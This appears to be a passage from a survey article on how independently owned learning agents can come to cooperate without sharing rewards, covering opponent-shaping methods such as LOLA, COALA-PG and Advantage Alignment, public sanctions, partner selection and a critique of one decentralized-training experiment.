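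Willis and colleagues list several ways to enforce a commitment outside a simulator. Reputation may be enough for owners who expect to deal with each other again. Companies can also sign a legal contract and sue if the other side doesn't pay. A court can award damages, but only months or years later, and it needs evidence of what the agents did, such as logs that both sides accept.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that pays automatically when a condition is met. If both owners deposit money in advance, neither can refuse to pay. But the program can act only on data that reach it. If payment depends on a river being clean, the program needs a sensor or a person to report that it is, and either side may try to tamper with that report.

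Another proposal is for each owner to submit a program that will act on its behalf. The other owners can read or simulate the program to check what it will do before they commit themselves, provided that the submitted program is the one its owner runs. A large neural network is harder to read than a simple rule, and simulating it covers only the situations someone thought to test.

Companies have also begun to build payment systems for AI agents. In May 2025, Coinbase introduced x402, which lets a program pay for a web service in digital currency as part of its request. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, uses digitally signed mandates to show what a user has authorised an agent to buy. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, adds public registries of agents' identities, feedback from past clients and the results of outside checks.

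A payment system can establish who authorised a payment, how much it was and whether it arrived, which is enough for a gift. It can also support a contract for conduct that leaves a digital record, such as delivering a file by a deadline, if the parties add a deposit and a test that both accept. Sharing a fixed fraction of rewards is harder to support because someone must know everything each agent earns. The system records only the income that passes through it, so an owner could hide earnings by routing them elsewhere, and it doesn't record benefits such as saved time.

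## Learning to cooperate without others' rewards

If agents' owners will neither reveal nor transfer rewards, each agent can learn only from its own reward, and independent learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma usually learn to defect. Researchers have tried to prevent this by giving agents a forecast of how a partner will learn, a public record of punishments or a choice of partners. Agents can then learn to cooperate while remaining selfish, although some of these methods still need the co-players' rewards during training.

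### Shaping a partner's learning

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma many times. The partner cooperates with probability $x$ in each round. The agent cooperates with probability $p$ if the partner has just cooperated and $q$ if it has just defected, so overall it cooperates in a fraction $c = q + (p-q)x$ of rounds. Their average rewards are

$$R_{\text{agent}} = 1 + 3x - c, \qquad R_{\text{partner}} = 1 - x + 3c$$

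An agent that treats $x$ as fixed gains by lowering $p$ and $q$, so it learns to defect. But its partner is learning too. As the partner cooperates more often, the partner's average reward changes at a rate of $3(p-q) - 1$, so the partner learns to cooperate if $p$ exceeds $q$ by more than $1/3$. An agent that anticipates this has a selfish reason to reciprocate.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues turned this idea into a learning rule, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the settings of the two policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the returns they produce. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent adjusts it to raise

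$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big)$$

which is the return it would get after the partner has taken one learning step of size $\eta$. In the example, let $x$ be 0.5, $p$ equal $q$, and $\eta$ be 0.1. If the agent raises $p$ by 0.01, it loses about 0.004 by cooperating more often. But the partner's next $x$ rises by 0.003, which is worth about 0.009 to the agent. Raising $q$ would push the partner the other way, so the agent lowers it. It ends up close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, and LOLA agents did learn this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

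The original form of LOLA needs access to the partner's network parameters and learning rate, as well as $V_2$, which depends on the partner's rewards. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, Foerster and colleagues also had a version that estimates the partner's parameters from its behaviour. That version still needs to know what the partner is trying to maximise. *COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA agent also assumes its partner learns naively, which is false when the partner uses LOLA too.

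### How extortion can turn into cooperation

An agent that shapes its partner has no incentive to stop at a fair outcome and can practice what game theorists call extortion. If it sets $q$ to 0 and $p$ to 0.4 in the example, the partner does best by always cooperating. The agent then averages 3.6 and the partner 1.2, barely more than the 1 the partner would get from mutual defection.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that learning-aware agents learn to extort naive learners in this way. But when two extorting agents then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. An extorting policy gives its partner a reason to cooperate more, so two agents with such policies push each other towards cooperation. Learning-aware agents also cooperated when they trained in a group that included naive learners.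 Without naive learners, they kept defecting against each other because they never saw how their behaviour changes a learner.

The COALA-PG method doesn't need the partner's network, learning rule or rewards. An agent plays the same partner for several episodes, and the partner updates its policy between them. The agent remembers all the episodes and maximises its total reward over them, so it can learn that its actions in an early episode affect how the partner behaves later.

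One complication is that a naive partner usually learns from many parallel games at once. With $B$ games, a single action has only a small influence on the partner's update, but the updated partner then plays in all $B$ games. COALA-PG therefore credits an action in game $b$ with

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(G^{\,b}_{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} G^{\,b'}_{\text{later}}\right)$$

where $G_{\text{now}}$ is the agent's remaining reward in the current episode and $G_{\text{later}}$ its reward in later episodes. An earlier method that put too much weight on the current episode left the whole group defecting.

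Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in a simplified two-player Clean Up. When paired with each other, its agents earned more than agents trained by earlier methods, divided the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less. With naive partners, they left most of the cleaning to the partner, though the partner still earned more than it did with agents trained by earlier methods. The results come from five runs. Naive agents would have learned this game too slowly from scratch, so the researchers set them up differently.

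### Advantage Alignment

Another way to shape a partner is to change how an agent's own actions earn credit. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replace agent 1's advantage $A^1_t$ at step $t$ with

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well so far, the sum is positive and the agent learns to favour actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and it learns to favour actions that hurt the partner.

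Suppose an agent and its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate half of the time, so each expects a reward of 2. Both cooperated in the last round, which gave the agent an advantage of 1, and the partner cooperates again in this one. Ignoring discounting, the agent gets credit of $1 + \beta$ for cooperating and $2 - 2\beta$ for defecting, so cooperating earns more if $\beta$ is above 1/3. If the partner had exploited the agent in the last round, the agent's past advantage would be −2, and defecting would earn more credit at any $\beta$.

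In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat. In a negotiation game, they cooperated with each other and resisted an opponent that always demanded everything. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards also did well with each other, but they never learned to retaliate when selfish agents exploited them.

In Commons Harvest, Duque and colleagues tested five copies of their agent alongside two unfamiliar agents that overharvest. Their agent scored 1.63 on the rescaled *Melting Pot* measure, compared with 0.94 for the best of the other methods. They chose this agent as the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably score lower.

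Advantage Alignment leaves each agent's objective selfish but still uses others' rewards. To estimate $A^2_t$, the algorithm trains a critic on the partner's reward. In the negotiation game, the researchers made both sides' values public because their method would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, which sums the advantages of all the others. Training seven agents in Commons Harvest therefore requires access to all seven rewards, as a team reward does. A single developer can arrange this access, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the method to train language models to cooperate without being exploited.

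### Working out a partner during play

The newest approach works without access to the partner's rewards or training. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, which set the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent received no label for its partner's type, so it had to infer the type from the partner's moves.

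Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues traced the cause by training agents in stages:

1. An agent that met only random fixed strategies learned to identify each one within a game and switch to the best response. It could then adapt during play, even with its network fixed.
2. A second agent, trained against the first, learned to extort it. The first agent adapts to whatever pays, so the second can make cooperation pay just enough.
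3. Two extorting agents, trained against each other, moved towards cooperation.

These stages resemble what Meulemans and colleagues found, but here the agent adapts within a single game and needs no separate group of naive learners. Training with a variety of partners is essential. Agents that trained only with other learners ended in mutual defection. So did agents that knew their partner's identity from the start of each game, probably because they no longer needed to adapt during play, which left the other agent no adaptation to shape. Baker's agents, described earlier, learned to reciprocate because they were unsure who shared their rewards. Here, uncertainty about the partner's strategy has a similar effect without combining the agents' rewards.

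Weis and colleagues achieved cooperation with both a standard actor-critic algorithm and a new one that predicts how a game will continue and simulates 15 rounds ahead before each move. The standard algorithm was less stable. In the third stage, some pairs of agents using it began to cooperate and then went back to defecting.

The experiment covers only one game with two actions, played by small networks. Perfectly rational agents would defect throughout a game of known length, but the researchers say that their networks are small enough to treat 100 rounds much like an endless game. It is therefore an open question whether more capable agents would learn to defect near the end. Because language models already adapt to what they read, the researchers suggest that these models could learn to cooperate in the same way, but they did not test any.

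### Learning from public disapproval

In larger groups, an agent may seldom meet the same partner twice, but it can learn what the group disapproves of. Vinitsky and colleagues gave every agent a public record of who punished whom, who could have punished but didn't, and what the punisher saw beforehand. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict which behaviour the group would punish. It gets a bonus for punishing when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for punishing at other times. As a result, the agents learn to punish the same behaviour and to avoid it themselves.

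The researchers tested this in two games where agents must agree on how to cooperate as well as do the work. In one, berries grow faster when more of the plants are the same colour, but half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. The other is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more reward than groups without it, even after subtracting the rewards lost to punishment. They punished at least as often, so the improvement came from punishing different behaviour.

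The method strengthens whatever pattern appears first, good or bad. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. In the Clean Up game, the gains faded unless the researchers stopped the classifiers from learning partway through training. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record.

This method doesn't require anyone to publish rewards, but everyone must recognise what counts as punishment. In these games, agents also change colour according to the work they last did, which makes free-riders easy to spot. The designer also gives every agent a bonus for punishing in line with the group. If agents had separate owners, an owner could gain by removing that bonus from its own agent and leaving the others to spend time on punishment.

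### Choosing one's partners

Agents can also discourage defection by avoiding defectors. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) had a population of selfish learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the earlier examples. In each round, every agent saw the others' last moves and chose one agent to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse.

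At first, nearly all the agents defected. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to choose partners that had just cooperated and to exploit them. But cooperators were now playing more games, and some began to earn enough for cooperation to spread. From about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to defect against partners that had defected and cooperate with the rest. After about 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation. When the researchers instead paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect and continued to do so throughout training.

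An agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating, and a game of mutual cooperation gives it 3. It therefore loses overall if defecting makes it miss, on average, more than a third of one such game later. This deterrent works only if agents have other partners to choose from and cannot escape a bad record by taking a new name. A marketplace could meet these conditions, but a car cannot choose which other cars it meets at a junction. Agents must also try cooperation often enough by chance to discover that it attracts partners. With less random exploration, the population had trouble moving on to cooperation.

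### Bonuses from an agent's own observations

Some methods add a bonus that an agent computes from what it sees. Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed one for social influence in 2019. The agent asks how the other agent $j$ would probably have acted if it had itself acted differently, and its bonus for an action $a_i$ is

$$I_i = \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid a_i, s)\,\log\frac{P(a_j \mid a_i, s)}{P(a_j \mid s)}$$

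The denominator averages over all the actions agent $i$ could have taken. Suppose a partner in Clean Up goes to the river 80% of the time if the agent stays in the orchard and 20% if the agent cleans, and the agent chooses each option half the time. Either choice earns the agent about 0.28 bits. The bonus therefore rewards an agent for changing what others do, whether or not the change helps them. This may be why the bonus improved results only slightly in Xiang and colleagues' Clean Up runs. Vinitsky and colleagues note that the method also requires access to the other agents' policies. An agent can instead learn a model of the other agents if it observes them for long enough.

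Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, reward agents for being predictable, roughly the reverse of a curiosity bonus. Each agent learns a model $f_i$ that predicts what it will observe after an action. Ideally, the bonus would depend on how well its neighbours' models predict what it does, but it cannot read those, so it uses its own:

$$r_i^{\text{bonus}} = -\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}\big\lVert o'_{i\cap j} - f_i(o_{i\cap j}, a_i)\big\rVert$$

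Here $N_i$ contains the agents within view, $o_{i\cap j}$ is the part of the scene that agents $i$ and $j$ can both see, and $o'_{i\cap j}$ is the same part one step later. The idea is that if one agent is close to a goal, its neighbour can expect it to go there and can therefore look for another goal.

In a navigation task with three agents, one version of this bonus raised the average score from 139 (standard error 14) to 156 (standard error 5), a difference that could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues note that the advantage disappeared in larger teams whose members had different abilities, where an agent's own model is probably a poor substitute for its neighbours'. The bonus can help agents coordinate, but it does not resolve a social dilemma, because a free-rider that never leaves the orchard is highly predictable. The agents in these tasks also already received a common team reward.

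### A large gap with an unclear cause

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they all want the same outcome. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, attributes much of the difficulty to the lack of information about other agents. A paper presented at the AAAI 2026 conference appears to show how large the cost can be. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks without colliding:

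| Training method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Central critic (MAPPO) | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| Independent learning (IPPO) | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Independent learning with learned extra rewards | −24.20 | 0.89 |

In the last method, each agent has a second network that learns to give it extra rewards based on its own observations. The fair comparison is with ordinary independent learning, and the difference of about 1 point was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows no benefit from the extra rewards. It also doesn't show that they caused the 26-point gap, since independent learners without them did almost as badly.

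Akella attributes the gap to the central critic, but the centrally trained agents also had a higher learning rate and more updates per batch of data. The gap also doesn't measure the value of reward sharing, because the environment's reward, as the paper defines it, already adds up the distances of all three agents.

The scores are hard to interpret. Distances and collisions can only lower the reward, so a positive average must include the bonuses the researcher added for covering or approaching landmarks. According to the paper's text, all three methods received these bonuses, but its list of settings omits them for the third method. An agent standing on a landmark is at distance zero, so better positions should mean more landmarks covered. The centrally trained agents covered the fewest, though Akella suggests that they found better positions overall. At least one centrally trained run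 started with a return of about 19, far above the final average. With three runs per method and only one task, the 26-point gap is weak evidence of how much decentralized training lowers performance in general.

### What decentralized methods still depend on

A method can give every agent its own network and its own selfish objective and still depend on conditions that a single designer provides.

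| Method | Does training use co-players' rewards? | What else must be available |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Yes, to predict the partner's learning step | The same partner, still learning |
| COALA-PG | No | The same partner, through several of its updates |
| Advantage Alignment | Yes, to estimate co-players' advantages | Repeated dealings within an episode |
| Inferring the partner during play | No | A long game with the same partner |
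| Public sanctions | No | A shared record of punishments |
| Partner selection | No | Lasting identities and a record of past moves |
| Social influence | No | Others' policies, or a model of them |
| ELIGN | Yes, through the team reward | Neighbours similar to the agent |

Most of these methods rely on agents meeting repeatedly, whereas reward sharing can make cooperation worthwhile even in a single game. Two cars that meet once at a junction gain nothing by shaping each other's future conduct. A public record of each car's conduct could still help if it follows the car from one meeting to the next.

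Researchers have mostly not measured how much agents lose by learning without others' rewards. These studies usually compare a new method with ordinary selfish learning or with earlier methods of the same kind. Duque and colleagues included agents trained on summed rewards in their comparison, but their own method also uses those rewards in training.

In nearly all of the experiments, the learning agents also came from one developer, used the same algorithm and trained together. Weis and colleagues' procedure would be the easiest for an owner working alone to copy, because random fixed strategies are easy to generate and reveal nobody's data. For the other half of the games, the owner would have to use copies of its own agent. Those copies would learn to cooperate with each other, but a rival's agent might respond differently to the same attempts at shaping.
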